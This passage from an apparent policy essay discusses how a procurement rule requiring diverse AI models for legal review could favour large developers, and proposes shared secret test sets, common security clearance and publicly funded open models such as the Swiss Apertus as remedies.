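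Qualifying might be the main obstacle. Several companies told the Autorité de la concurrence that the high cost of complying with regulation could favour established firms. A diversity rule could add to that cost if every developer had to write thousands of test orders, commission a lineage check and obtain security clearance separately for each agency. The leading companies could afford this and might welcome it, but a small firm with a good legal model could not afford it.

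Governments could reduce this advantage by paying for a shared set of secret test orders and letting any developer take the test. They could also accept one security clearance across all agencies. The rule should not require a leading model or list approved companies, since either would protect the companies that led the market when the legislature passed it. Firms that adapt open-weight models could then compete, as Harvey has, but they would add a new base model to the market only by building on one that nobody else uses.

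Public funding is a more promising way to get a separate base model than a purchasing rule. In September 2025, a group of Swiss public institutions released Apertus, a model with up to 70 billion parameters, and opened its weights, training methods and data to inspection. It is much weaker than the leading commercial models, which on current evidence would probably rule it out as the only reviewer for difficult cases. But outsiders can use its open training record to check for distillation and shared sources, and no commercial developer in the September ranking offers such a record. Several countries could share the cost of a stronger successor and of extra training on their own statutes and tribunal decisions. A court or tribunal would have to control each country's copy, as with a foreign open-weight model.
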